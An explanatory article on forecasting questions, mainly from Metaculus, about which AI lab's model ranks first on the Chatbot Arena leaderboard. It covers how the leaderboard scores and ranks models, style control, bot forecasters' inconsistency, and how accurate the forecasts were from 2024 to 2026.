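# Metaculus questions on which lab's model leads the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

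## How Chatbot Arena ranks models and what Metaculus asked about it

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads two anonymous answers and picks the better one, and the site turns millions of these votes into a leaderboard. The leaderboard is a convenient subject for forecasting questions because anyone can look up which company's model is first on a given day. In 2024 and 2025, Metaculus, a website where people and computer programs estimate the chances of future events, asked whether particular AI developers would hold first place at the end of a quarter. The candidates were OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Llama). The usefulness of such a forecast depends on how the site computes ranks and on which people or programs made the forecast.

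### From a vote to a score

The site began as a university project run by LMSYS, an organisation that grew out of a collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced it on 3 May 2023 with a first leaderboard of nine openly available models and about 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13b, which the group had built, ranked first. The site later became LMArena and then Arena. By April 2025 it had collected more than 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the rankings.

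To vote, a visitor enters a prompt on any subject. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both until one seems better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It discards conversations that mention a model or company name, since those votes are no longer blind.

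*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the site draws pairs of models at random, favouring those where another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. To stop frequently drawn pairs from dominating the result, it weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair.

Votes become scores through a formula that chess players know as Elo. If two models have scores A and B, the predicted chance that the first one wins is

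1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

On 5 February 2026, Google's gemini-3-pro led with 1487 points and xAI's grok-4.1-thinking followed with 1475, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), a question on another forecasting site. The 12-point difference gives 10^(−0.03), or about 0.933, so the leader should win about 1/1.933, or 51.7%, of votes against the runner-up, with a tie counting as half a win. A 100-point gap would mean 64%. Establishing a 12-point lead from direct contests alone takes about 3,200 votes, enough to shrink the usual 95% margin of error to 1.7 percentage points, though votes against other models also help. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 1487 has no meaning by itself.

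At first the site updated scores after every vote, as chess federations do after every game. The winner gained points and the loser lost them, in proportion to how surprising the result was. Recent votes counted for more, which suits chess players, who improve and decline, but not most chatbot versions, which stay fixed. The site also has the whole history of votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) therefore announced a move to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that keeps the same win-probability curve but fits all the scores at once. It finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, regardless of their order. The published equations use powers of e instead of 10, so one unit there equals about 174 leaderboard points. The site calls the result the Arena score, though many people still call it an Elo.

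### How two labs can both be first

A score estimated from votes has a margin of error, and the 2024 leaderboard accounted for that margin when ranking models. Its main column was Rank (UB), where UB stands for upper bound. A model's Rank (UB) is one plus the number of models that are statistically better than it, meaning models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own.

| Model | Arena score | Confidence interval | Rank (UB) |
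|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, from lab X | 1400 | 1394–1406 | 1 |
| Model 2, from lab Y | 1392 | 1385–1399 | 1 |
| Model 3, from lab Z | 1380 | 1374–1386 | 2 |

Model 1 scores eight points higher than model 2, but the lower end of its confidence interval (1394) is below the upper end of model 2's (1399). No model is statistically better than model 2, so labs X and Y are both first. Model 3's interval overlaps model 2's by one point but falls entirely below model 1's. Only model 1 is statistically better than model 3, so model 3 is second.

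The rule is designed to err toward ranking models too high. Chiang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it ranks no model below its true position; a guarantee against ranking models too high would need the opposite comparison. A shared first place is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good, because one of them may be new and have few votes, which widens its interval. Under its April 2026 rules, the site lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

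Changes in method can also create ties. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a new weighting of votes in July 2025 that widened the intervals and so increased the number of ties. Arena has since removed ties from the main column. It now gives each model its own rank by score and shows the uncertainty beside it as a "rank spread", from the best to the worst place the model could plausibly hold. The best place is the old Rank (UB). Model 2 in the table, which ranked first under the old method, would now rank second on the same votes, with a spread of 1 to 3.

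### Style control

People may prefer an answer because it is long and neatly laid out. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment for this, called style control, less than three weeks before Metaculus opened its September 2024 questions.

Style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model. In the ordinary calculation, each vote is a row of numbers, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for all the rest, along with the result. Style control adds four numbers to the row for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each difference is divided by the sum of the two answers' values, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The calculation then estimates a coefficient for each style feature along with a score for each model. If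 longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the length coefficient absorbs that advantage and the models' scores no longer include it.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists, the next largest. In the overall ranking, the adjustment moved xAI's small Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest was first with or without the adjustment. On the subset of hard prompts, however, the adjustment left it tied for first with a Claude model and a Gemini model, each from a different lab.

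The adjustment can overcorrect. If an answer is long because it works through the problem, removing the effect of length also removes some of the credit for quality. LMSYS acknowledged this and proposed randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. By October 2026 the adjusted ranking was the site's default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party copy of the data. A forecasting question about first place therefore has to specify whether it means the adjusted or the unadjusted ranking.

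### The form of the Metaculus questions

Metaculus' *Will a ChatGPT model be ranked #1 overall* (2024) is typical. It opened on 16 September 2024, closed the next day and concerned the leaderboard at the end of that month. Metaculus ran matching questions about Llama, Gemini, Claude and Grok on the same dates. Because these were five separate Yes/No questions, their probabilities did not have to add up to 100%. Metaculus' *Will a Gemini model be ranked #1 overall* (2025) and Metaculus' *Will an OpenAI model be ranked #1 overall* (2025) each opened and closed within a single day in mid-June 2025 and concerned the leaderboard at the end of that month. The change from "a ChatGPT model" to "an OpenAI model" broadens the question, because OpenAI also releases models under other names.

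The percentage at the top of a Metaculus question is the community prediction, the median of everyone's current forecasts, with recent ones weighted more heavily. When the outcome is known, Metaculus officially resolves the question as Yes or No. It can also annul a question, which cancels it without scoring anyone. The leaderboard questions had a "spot scoring time" on the day they closed, and only the forecasts standing at that moment counted toward scores.

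Metaculus tournaments use peer scores, which measure a forecaster against the others on the same question and add up to zero. The Brier score is simpler for judging a single published percentage. It is the square of the difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is Yes and 0.64 if it is No, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Differences between good forecasters are small. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives averages over many questions of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional track records, and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on one leaderboard in October 2025. A handful of leaderboard questions cannot show whether a forecaster is skilled, because an event correctly given an 80% chance still fails to happen one time in five.

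### Bots, professionals and question weights

Every one of these questions carries the setting "Include Bots: Yes". That matters a good deal for what "community" means here.

Starting in July 2024, Metaculus ran quarterly contests with $30,000 in prizes for bots, which were automated forecasters built on the kind of language models that Chatbot Arena ranks. The first contest had more than 300 Yes/No questions. Each stayed open for 24 hours, and only the last forecast counted. Ten paid professional forecasters answered some of the same questions in a private area, so that the bots could be compared with humans but could not copy them. The September 2024 leaderboard questions match this format exactly, though their pages do not name a tournament. The bot contest also included every question from the Quarterly Cup, a Metaculus contest for people, so the same leaderboard questions could also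 have been posted for people elsewhere on the site. Most of the 26 to 28 forecasters on each question were probably bots.

The evidence is stronger for the two June 2025 leaderboard questions, where the community prediction is almost certainly a median of bots. Metaculus reports that 54 outside bot-makers and 42 in-house bots took part in its bot tournament that quarter, and that each question stayed open for just two hours. The two leaderboard questions had 81 and 83 forecasters and a "question weight" of 80%. Questions for the professionals and the Quarterly Cup all had a weight of 1, which suggests that these two belonged to the bot tournament.

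Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with professional forecasters on the questions both had answered, using a score on which zero means equal accuracy. The bots were less accurate, scoring −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, and the margin of error excluded zero both times. A bot's leaderboard forecast from either quarter is therefore weaker evidence than a professional's would have been. Bots have improved since then. One placed 33rd among 1,130 people in Metaculus's spring 2026 cup, although it was only 33rd of 54 among those who answered most of the questions. Some of the bots ran on models from the labs they were forecasting about, since Metaculus's own entrants in 2024 included one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and another on Claude.

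Metaculus multiplies a bot's score on each question by a weight that accounts for overlap between questions. If Gemini finishes first, Claude and Grok probably do not, so five questions about one race hold less information than five unrelated ones. In 2024 Metaculus proposed giving each question in a related group of N a weight of log₂(N+1)/(N+1). Two related questions would get 0.53 each. Five would get 0.43 each, so the set would count as about 2.2 independent questions. The formula doesn't yield the 80% weight of June 2025 for any group size, so Metaculus must have set that figure another way.

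### Who wins a tie

Good Judgment Open asks a single question with a list of labs to choose from. Its question for May 2025, *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*, went by Rank (UB). If two labs tied for first place, the one with the higher Arena score won, and if their scores were also equal, the one with more votes won. In the invented table, lab X would win outright. In 2026, Good Judgment Open kept the tie rule and excluded models whose scores the site still marked as preliminary.

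Polymarket, where traders bet money on outcomes, has used several rules. Its market for 31 December 2024, as reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks such markets, used the highest Arena score, not the rank. An exact tie went to the model whose name came first alphabetically, so Claude would have beaten Gemini. The August 2025 market broke ties by the alphabetical order of company names instead and used scores with style control off, as Struct's *Will Meta have the top AI model on August 31* shows. Struct's *Will Mistral have a #1 AI model*, on the French developer's chances in 2026, has the most lenient rule, under which a tie for first place is enough for Yes, so two tied labs would both count as winners.

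It is unclear which of these approaches Metaculus took. "Ranked #1 overall" could mean sole or shared first place, and because each lab has a separate question, two questions could in principle resolve Yes on the same day.

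## The September 2024 forecasts and the leaders up to the end of that year

In September 2024, Metaculus asked which lab would be first on Chatbot Arena at the end of the quarter. OpenAI had led for all but about a month since May 2023, when GPT-4, its best model at the time, joined the site and replaced Vicuna in first place. Versions of GPT-4 then stayed first until 26 March 2024, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog.

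Metaculus users were already forecasting the leaderboard in 2023. In August, Metaculus' *Will a non-proprietary LLM be in the top 5* (2023) drew 103 forecasters, who gave a 1% chance that such a model would be in the top five at the end of September, and none was. A month later, NMorrison (2023) asked for a date in *When will an LLM replace GPT-4 at the top*. The community prediction was 19 April 2024, only 24 days after the actual change. But forecasters could revise their dates until the question resolved, so this may reflect what they thought in March 2024 rather than the previous autumn. The first documented questions about named labs are from September 2024, and none is on record for the fourth quarter of that year.

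### Two interruptions to OpenAI's lead

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 by 1253 points to 1251, according to MSPoweruser's *Claude 3 Opus beats OpenAI's GPT-4 in important chatbot ranking*. A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of votes. In *What is the LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard?*, the software company Klu's copy of the ranking from 25 September 2024, even models with more than 60,000 votes had margins of error of about three points. Under Rank (UB), which allows for those margins, the two labs would probably have shared first place, though the news coverage reported a clear change of leader.

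The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that a new version of GPT-4 had regained the lead by 12 April, although Claude stayed ahead on requests longer than 500 tokens. Anthropic had led for about two and a half weeks. On 8 May Good Judgment Open listed GPT-4-Turbo as the leader, with 1258 points. On 24 May another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had the highest score, 1287, according to *What will the highest elo of an open-source model on chatbot arena* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Manifold.

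Google took first place at the start of August, when an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro entered with 1300 points, against 1286 for GPT-4o and 1271 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the technology newsletter OODA Loop. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced the result on Google's blog in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more*, and Google mentioned its lead at a product launch on 13 August. OpenAI was meanwhile testing a new ChatGPT-4o on the site under the name "anonymous-chatbot". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024) reported that, after a week and more than 11,000 votes, the model appeared on the leaderboard on 14 August with 1314 points, 17 ahead of Gemini.

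These dates come mostly from news reports. Arena has since published the leaderboard's full history from May 2023 as a dataset, so anyone can check the dates.

### Four forecasts that add up to 165.5%

OpenAI had been back in the lead for a month when Metaculus opened its questions on 16 September. The table shows the four documented forecasts, including those from Metaculus' *Will a Grok model be ranked #1 overall* (2024) and *Will a Claude model be ranked #1 overall* (2024). The forecast for Meta's Llama is undocumented.

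| Model family | Community prediction | Forecasters | Outcome | Rescaled to total 100% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 79% | 28 | Yes | 48% | 0.044 |
| Grok | 37.5% | 28 | No | 23% | 0.141 |
| Gemini | 35% | 26 | No | 21% | 0.123 |
| Claude | 14% | 26 | No | 8% | 0.020 |

The favourite won, but the four probabilities add up to 165.5%. If only one lab can be first, they should add up to at most 100%, and including any probability for Llama would increase the excess.

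Metaculus resolved the ChatGPT question as Yes on 1 October, but the leader on 25 September was OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. It had 1355 points and ChatGPT-4o-latest had 1335, and their confidence intervals in Klu's copy did not overlap. A strict reader could have questioned whether o1-preview was "a ChatGPT model". By 8 October, ChatGPT-4o-latest was again OpenAI's highest-ranked model, according to Good Judgment Open's *Among the best (highest ranked) large language model (LLM) of each organization* (2024). So either ChatGPT-4o-latest had already regained first place by the end of September, or Metaculus counted o1-preview as a ChatGPT model. The later wording, "an OpenAI model", avoids this ambiguity.

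### How accurate the forecasts were

The four forecasts have a mean Brier score of 0.082, which is better than the 0.188 they would have scored by giving each of the four families 25%. The forecasts for Grok and Gemini account for 80% of the total error.

Rescaling the forecasts to 100% makes the score worse, at 0.094, because it cuts ChatGPT's correct 79% to 48%. Keeping the 79% and dividing the remaining 21% among the three rivals in the same proportions as before would have worked better, giving Grok about 9%, Gemini 8.5% and Claude 3.4%, for a mean score of 0.015. The forecasters had a good estimate for the favourite but did not use it when they estimated the others' chances.

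Someone who named the current leader with complete confidence would have scored a perfect zero. One success is little evidence for that rule, but the earlier record gives a rough idea of how often it worked. If the reported dates are exact, OpenAI led on 216 days from 1 January to 2 September 2024, and on 27 of them, or one in eight, a rival was in front two weeks later. All 27 come from two episodes, Claude's in the spring and Gemini's in August, so the true rate could easily have been half or double that. Still, the record suggests roughly 12.5% for all of OpenAI's rivals combined, whereas the forecasts gave Grok, Gemini and Claude 86.5% between them. A forecaster who gave OpenAI 87.5% and split the rest equally among those three would have scored 0.005.

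### Whether ties can excuse the sum

If a shared first place counts as Yes for each lab, the probabilities can add up to more than 100% without contradiction. Their sum, 1.655, is then the average number of labs forecasters expect in first place. This implies a 65.5% chance of a tie if no more than two labs ever tie, or about 33% if every tie involves three labs.

Nothing on the leaderboard justified these numbers. On 25 September, the lower bound of ChatGPT-4o-latest's confidence interval was 1329, and the upper bound for Google's best model was 1304. Google's model was even further behind o1-preview. A tie by the end of the month would have required a strong new model from a rival, which could just as well have won outright.

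The way Metaculus combines forecasts is unlikely to explain a total above 100% either. Each percentage in the table is a separate median, and the medians of consistent forecasts can add up to more than 100%. But leaving ties aside, a consistent forecaster who gives ChatGPT at least 79% can give Grok at most 21%. About half of the forecasters gave ChatGPT at least 79%, and about half gave Grok at least 37.5%. If all of them were consistent, they formed two separate groups with almost nobody in between. It is much more likely that many of them contradicted themselves.

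Most of them were probably bots. That same quarter, while Metaculus' bot tournament was still running, its *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* found this fault in even the top bots, describing them as "significantly self-inconsistent" on logically related questions.

Liptay (2024) measured the inconsistency after the tournament in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*. One set of linked questions asked about the total value of all cryptocurrencies on 29 September. The chance of a value above $1.5 trillion must equal the chance of one above $2 trillion plus the chance of one in between. Across such sets, the professionals' forecasts for the two parts added up to 1.02 times their forecast for the whole on average. The figure was 1.24 for the median of the nine best bots, and most individual bots did considerably worse. The analysis does not report the leaderboard questions separately,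 but an excess of 24% on two parts makes an excess of 65.5% on four less surprising, especially if the latter figure includes weaker bots.

Liptay also found that the bots overestimated the chance of Yes. Events that the best bots gave about a 29% chance happened 12% of the time. Liptay suggested lowering a bot forecast of 30% to 20%. Cutting the Grok and Gemini forecasts by the same third would lower them to 25% and 23%, but the four forecasts would still add up to 141%. This bias therefore explains some of the excess over 100%, but not most of it.

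### Grok at 37.5%

Grok had the second-highest forecast, slightly above Gemini's 35%. There was more reason to expect Gemini to lead, since Google had led in August and xAI had never led.

An early version of Grok-2 had debuted publicly in third place on 14 August, with more than 12,000 votes, according to an LMSYS post reproduced in Maginative's *xAI launches Grok-2 models with image generation capabilities*. Wccftech's *Elon Musk Takes Aim At OpenAI* put its score at 1281, 33 points behind ChatGPT-4o. By 25 September the released version had reached 1294, but OpenAI's lead had grown to 41 points with ChatGPT-4o-latest and 61 with o1-preview. At that gap, o1-preview would be expected to beat Grok-2 in about 59% of votes.

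Some coverage made xAI look closer to the top. InfoQ's *Grok-2 Beta Version Released on X Platform* (2024) quoted a post that put Grok-2 second. Grok-2 could rank second even though xAI ranked third among the labs. Before the o1 models arrived, Grok-2 and Gemini would have shared second place under Rank (UB) because their confidence intervals overlapped, but Gemini's higher score put Google second among the labs.

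A bot whose news sources mentioned "second place" but not the scores might well have treated first place as within reach. This is a guess about these forecasts, but Metaculus named inaccurate information as a big source of error for its own bots. One of them gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would stop being a candidate for US vice president by 1 October, because it had missed in its news sources that he was already running.

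The 37.5% probability for xAI was not reasonable. Grok-2 already had about 24,000 votes on 25 September and a margin of error of four points, so further voting was very unlikely to raise its score by 40 points. xAI would have had to release a much better model within two weeks, a month after launching Grok-2, and collect enough votes for it to be listed. If all rivals together had about a one-in-eight chance, a few percent for xAI would have been easier to defend. Good Judgment Open still had xAI in third place among the labs on 8 October.

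### Three changes in just over three weeks

OpenAI's lead, which looked safe in September, did not last to the end of the year. In mid-November Google entered an experimental model, Gemini-Exp-1114, which collected more than 6,000 votes in a week. Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model* reported that it scored 1344, up from 1301 for Google's previous model, and shared first place with ChatGPT-4o-latest. If Metaculus had asked about that week and counted ties as Yes, both the ChatGPT and the Gemini questions would have resolved Yes.

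Google's score of 1344 was also higher than o1-preview's at the time. o1-preview had therefore lost at least 11 points since late September, when its score of 1355 was based on fewer than 3,000 votes. The Decoder warned then that such a small sample could distort the result.

On 21 November a new version of ChatGPT-4o passed Gemini, returning OpenAI to first place. Good Judgment Open still listed the model first on 5 December, with 1366 points. The next day Google released Gemini-Exp-1206, which took the lead in both the overall ranking and the version with style control, according to Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024).

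A Metaculus-style question would thus have resolved to OpenAI for 30 November and Google for 6 December. Naming the current leader, which was a perfect rule in September, would have succeeded or failed depending on the exact day the question resolved. A forecast of OpenAI made on 22 November would have been correct through 5 December but wrong the next day.

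## The 2025 forecasts, an annulled question and the leaders since

Google led Chatbot Arena for most of 2025, and Anthropic had overtaken it by late spring 2026. None of Metaculus's documented questions about first place in 2025 has a recorded Yes or No outcome. Metaculus annulled the one about Google, and the outcomes of two about OpenAI are undocumented. The forecasts can still be compared with the labs that led.

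### The leaders from March 2025 to June 2026

Arena announced on 25 March 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken first place, 40 points ahead of xAI's Grok-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A 40-point lead, which means winning about 56% of votes, is large for the top of this leaderboard. The comparison suggests that the other two models had led until then. xAI released Grok-3 in February, so it probably led for a while, less than six months after Metaculus forecasters had given it a 37.5% chance based on far too little evidence.

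Most of the later figures come from the background notes to forecasting questions, such as Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025). The evidence for June 2026 is a market price reported in Struct's *Will Anthropic be the first company to have an AI model hit*. Polymarket traders gave Anthropic's claude-opus-4-6-thinking a 100% chance of being the best model on 13 June. Prices usually get that high only when traders can already see the result.

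| Date | First place | Second place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, about 40 points behind | Arena |
| 14 April 2025 | Google | OpenAI, with xAI third | Good Judgment Open |
| 21 May 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, 1446 | Not given | Good Judgment Open |
| 27 May 2025 | Google, same model, 1446 | OpenAI, o3, 1435 | Good Judgment Open |
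| 30 September 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1456 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1, 1449 | Good Judgment Open |
| 10 November 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1452 | Not given | Good Judgment Open |
| 5 February 2026 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro, 1487 | xAI, Grok 4.1, 1475 | Good Judgment Open |
| 13 June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | Struct |

Google led narrowly, by 11 points in May, 7 in September and 12 in February, each time over a different lab. A 7-point lead means winning 51% of votes against the runner-up. The lower places also changed quickly. xAI was third in April 2025, fifth or lower in mid-October and second the following February.

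The scores are only a rough measure of progress, because a model's score depends on the votes and rivals in the calculation and can change even if the model stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed under the same name throughout, lost four points between the end of September and 10 November.

### OpenAI's chances for the end of 2025

The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI top the Chatbot Arena Leaderboard on December 31, 2025?* had 48 forecasters by 15 January 2025. Their forecast is undocumented, but a later one appears in a list of related questions beside another leaderboard question, *What will be the difference between the Arena Score of o3* (skmmcj, 2025). The list, which dates from some time after 5 April 2025, gives OpenAI a 23% chance and shows the figure "1.3k", probably the number of forecasters.

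That would be a very large crowd for a leaderboard question. The question may have been part of Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025), which could explain the size. The contest, held annually with the blogger Scott Alexander, had 36 questions, including some on AI, and $10,000 in prizes. Entrants had until 31 January to submit forecasts. The dates fit, but no available list of the contest's questions confirms this.

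The resolution is undocumented as well, though it was almost certainly No. Google was first on 14 November 2025 and on 5 February 2026, so a Yes would have required OpenAI to take the lead and lose it between those dates. If the question resolved No, the 23% forecast has a Brier score of 0.053. An equal split between OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and everyone else would have given OpenAI 20% and scored 0.040. The forecasters were right to doubt OpenAI, but their forecast was hardly more informative than that split.

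### Forecasts from the first quarter

Metaculus did have a question about scores in early 2025, in which skmmcj asked how many points OpenAI's o3 would be ahead of or behind the next best model on 5 April. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 but had not yet released it. Forecasters spread their probability over margins from −30 to +30 points and assigned the rest to results outside that range.

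Metaculus also posted a version that allowed bots, *What will be the difference between the Arena Score of o3* (2025), which opened and closed on 3 February. Its 23 forecasters had a median of +19.2 points, which would have made o3 a clear leader. They gave a 38.5% chance of a lead above 30 points and a 12.5% chance of a deficit of more than 30. By about 20 February, the 84 forecasters on skmmcj's question, which belonged to the Quarterly Cup for people, leaned the other way, giving a 57.3% chance of a deficit of more than 30 points and only a 1.3% chance of a lead of more than 30.

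The question resolved as "less than −30", so the second group was right. The people had two and a half more weeks of news than the bots, so the result does not show that they were better forecasters. It also does not show that o3 was a poor model. The version of o3 that was second on the leaderboard in late May has the date 16 April 2025 in its name, 11 days after the question resolved. o3 was therefore probably missing from the leaderboard on 5 April, and Metaculus probably counted its absence as a result below the range. If so, forecasters needed to predict when OpenAI would release o3, and the strength of the model hardly mattered.

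Two more Metaculus questions that quarter were about Chinese labs. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all OpenAI* (2025) concerned the end of March, and on 12 March 32 forecasters gave a 26.1% chance of Yes. It resolved No, for a Brier score of 0.068. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all xAI* also resolved No, but its forecast is undocumented. The OpenAI question had a weight of 50%, exactly what the formula Metaculus proposed in 2024 gives for a group of three related questions, so there may have been a third about another American lab.

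A Chinese model had already done better than many people expected. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model* (2024), a question on the American research institute's forecasting site, asked in October 2024 whether a Chinese model would reach the top three within a year. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, ranked third on 23 January 2025, three and a half months later. The 88 participants' final forecast was 30%.

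That forecast looks too low even without hindsight. The model needed to be in the top three only once in twelve months, which is much easier than being there on a set date. Ties made it easier still, since more than three models could hold a rank of 3 or better under Rank (UB). But a single outcome is weak evidence of the group's skill.

### Gemini at 69.6% and OpenAI at 35%

The June 2025 questions are the closest match to those of September 2024. On 14 June, 81 forecasters gave Google a 69.6% chance of being first at the end of the month in Metaculus' *Will a Gemini model be ranked #1 overall on the Chatbot Arena* (2025). A day later, 83 forecasters gave OpenAI a 35% chance in Metaculus' *Will an OpenAI model be ranked #1 overall on the Chatbot Arena* (2025). There is no record of matching questions on Claude and Grok.

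The two forecasts add up to 104.6%, compared with 114% for ChatGPT and Gemini in September, which suggests that the June forecasters were more consistent. The spread of opinion suggests the same. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 35% to 80% for Gemini and from 20% to 60% for OpenAI. A quarter of forecasters therefore gave Gemini at least 80% and a quarter gave OpenAI at most 20%, while a quarter gave Gemini at most 35% and a quarter gave OpenAI at least 60%. These look like the same two groups in both forecasts, one expecting Google to stay first and a smaller one expecting OpenAI to overtake it.

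Even so, a total of 104.6% leaves no probability for Anthropic or xAI, although xAI had probably led as recently as the winter. The 69.6% for Google was also low for a lab that was already first. In 2024 the leader had lost its place within two weeks about one time in eight, which would suggest around 87% for Google. Google led o3 by only 11 points, but a small lead based on many votes usually lasts until somebody releases a new model.

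Google was first in late May and at the end of September, so it was probably first on 30 June too. In that case the two forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.092 and 0.123, with a mean of 0.107. The Gemini forecast has no official score because Metaculus annulled its question. The OpenAI question was closed and awaiting resolution in the last available record, so it is unclear whether Metaculus annulled it too.

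The only Metaculus item on record for the third quarter of 2025 is a proposed question, *Will OpenAI release an open-source language model*, about whether such a model would rank in the top 35 before October. A moderator had not yet approved it. The only fourth-quarter question on record is the one about OpenAI at the end of the year.

### The annulment and the changes to the site

Metaculus gives no reason for annulling the Gemini question. Chatbot Arena changed in 2025 in ways that could make a question about "#1 overall" harder to resolve, but nothing links those changes to the annulment.

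One change was a new layout. On 27 May Good Judgment Open added a note to its open questions that it would now use the site's "Text Arena" leaderboard. It later resolved questions for September, October and November, so people could still find the leader under the new layout. The layout was also more than two weeks old when Metaculus opened its June questions, so anyone writing a question in mid-June could have taken it into account.

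The default ranking also changed. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, started as an option in 2024. By December 2025 it was on by default, according to the rules of a Polymarket market reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*. The date of the switch is undocumented, so it may have come before or after the June questions. If it came between the forecast and the resolution, it changed the meaning of "overall" while the question was open, but it would have affected the outcome only if the two rankings had different leaders at the end of June. There is no evidence that they did.

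Polymarket avoided the problem by naming the style control setting in its rules. Its August 2025 market used scores with style control off, and its December market had "Style Control On" in the title.

### How other crowds did

Good Judgment Open has the best record of outcomes for 2025. The table compares its results with those from RAND and Metaculus. The percentages are the chances each crowd gave to what happened, and the Brier scores treat each percentage as a Yes/No forecast.

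| Crowd | What happened | Forecast | Made how long before | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Chinese model in the top three, 23 January 2025 | 30% | Final forecast, up to the day itself | 0.490 |
| Metaculus | No Chinese model above OpenAI's best, end of March 2025 | 73.9% | 19 days | 0.068 |
| Good Judgment Open | xAI third among the labs, 11 April 2025 | 25% | About a day | 0.563 |
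| Good Judgment Open | Google first, 30 September 2025 | 84% | About a day | 0.026 |
| Good Judgment Open | xAI fifth or lower, 17 October 2025 | 95% | About a day | 0.003 |
| Good Judgment Open | Google first, 14 November 2025 | 93% | About a day | 0.005 |

The final forecasts from Good Judgment Open look much better than the 69.6% that Metaculus had for Gemini, but they had the big advantage of being made later. Good Judgment Open suspends its questions about a day before the outcome, when everyone can already see who is first, while Metaculus closed its June questions more than two weeks ahead. The 93% for Google in November mostly reflected the leaderboard at the time. OpenAI was first when that question opened in December 2024, and the crowd's early forecasts are undocumented.

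84% looks low with a day to go. Some forecasters may have allowed for a surprise release, but others had probably stopped updating. The November question received 340 forecasts from 67 forecasters over eleven months, or about five per person.

Outdated forecasts may also explain the poor result on xAI's rank in April. The crowd gave 33% to fourth place and only 25% to third place, the correct answer. xAI had been third when the question opened six months earlier and was third again on 14 April. Another possible reason is that an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked near the top that month, which could have briefly pushed xAI down a place.

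Polymarket traders forecast the leader further ahead. On 3 January 2025, they gave Gemini an 83% chance of leading at the end of the month, ChatGPT 13%, Claude 2% and Grok 1%, according to prices Mousterou recorded on the AI website Hugging Face. With Llama and other models included, the total was just over 100%. If the prices added up to 165%, traders could make a safe profit by betting against every lab, which would push the total back down. Separate Metaculus questions lack this correction. Good Judgment Open keeps the total at 100% by having each forecaster divide it among the labs.

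### Forecasts made months ahead

The current leader is a good guess for who will lead next week, but not for who will lead next year. OpenAI was first in May 2024, Google in May 2025 and, almost certainly, Anthropic in May 2026. Polymarket traders gave Anthropic a 97% chance of leading at the end of that month, according to Struct's *Will Company D have the top AI model on April 30*.

Good Judgment Open had asked a year earlier who would lead on 22 May 2026. On an unknown date before then, its crowd gave Google 52%, OpenAI 20% and Anthropic 13%, with Anthropic down eight percentage points from a month earlier. The official outcome is undocumented, but if the market was right about the end of May, the crowd had probably put too much weight on Google's lead.

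A similar question on Good Judgment Open, for 29 May 2026, opened on 11 February, when Google was 12 points ahead of xAI. Within about a day, the forecast was 34% for Anthropic, 29.5% for Google and 22% for xAI. Anthropic was the favourite three and a half months ahead, even though it was not in the top two on the leaderboard. Each of the five options had started at 20%, according to the recorded changes. A few people could have produced such early figures, so they are weak evidence of the wider crowd's view.

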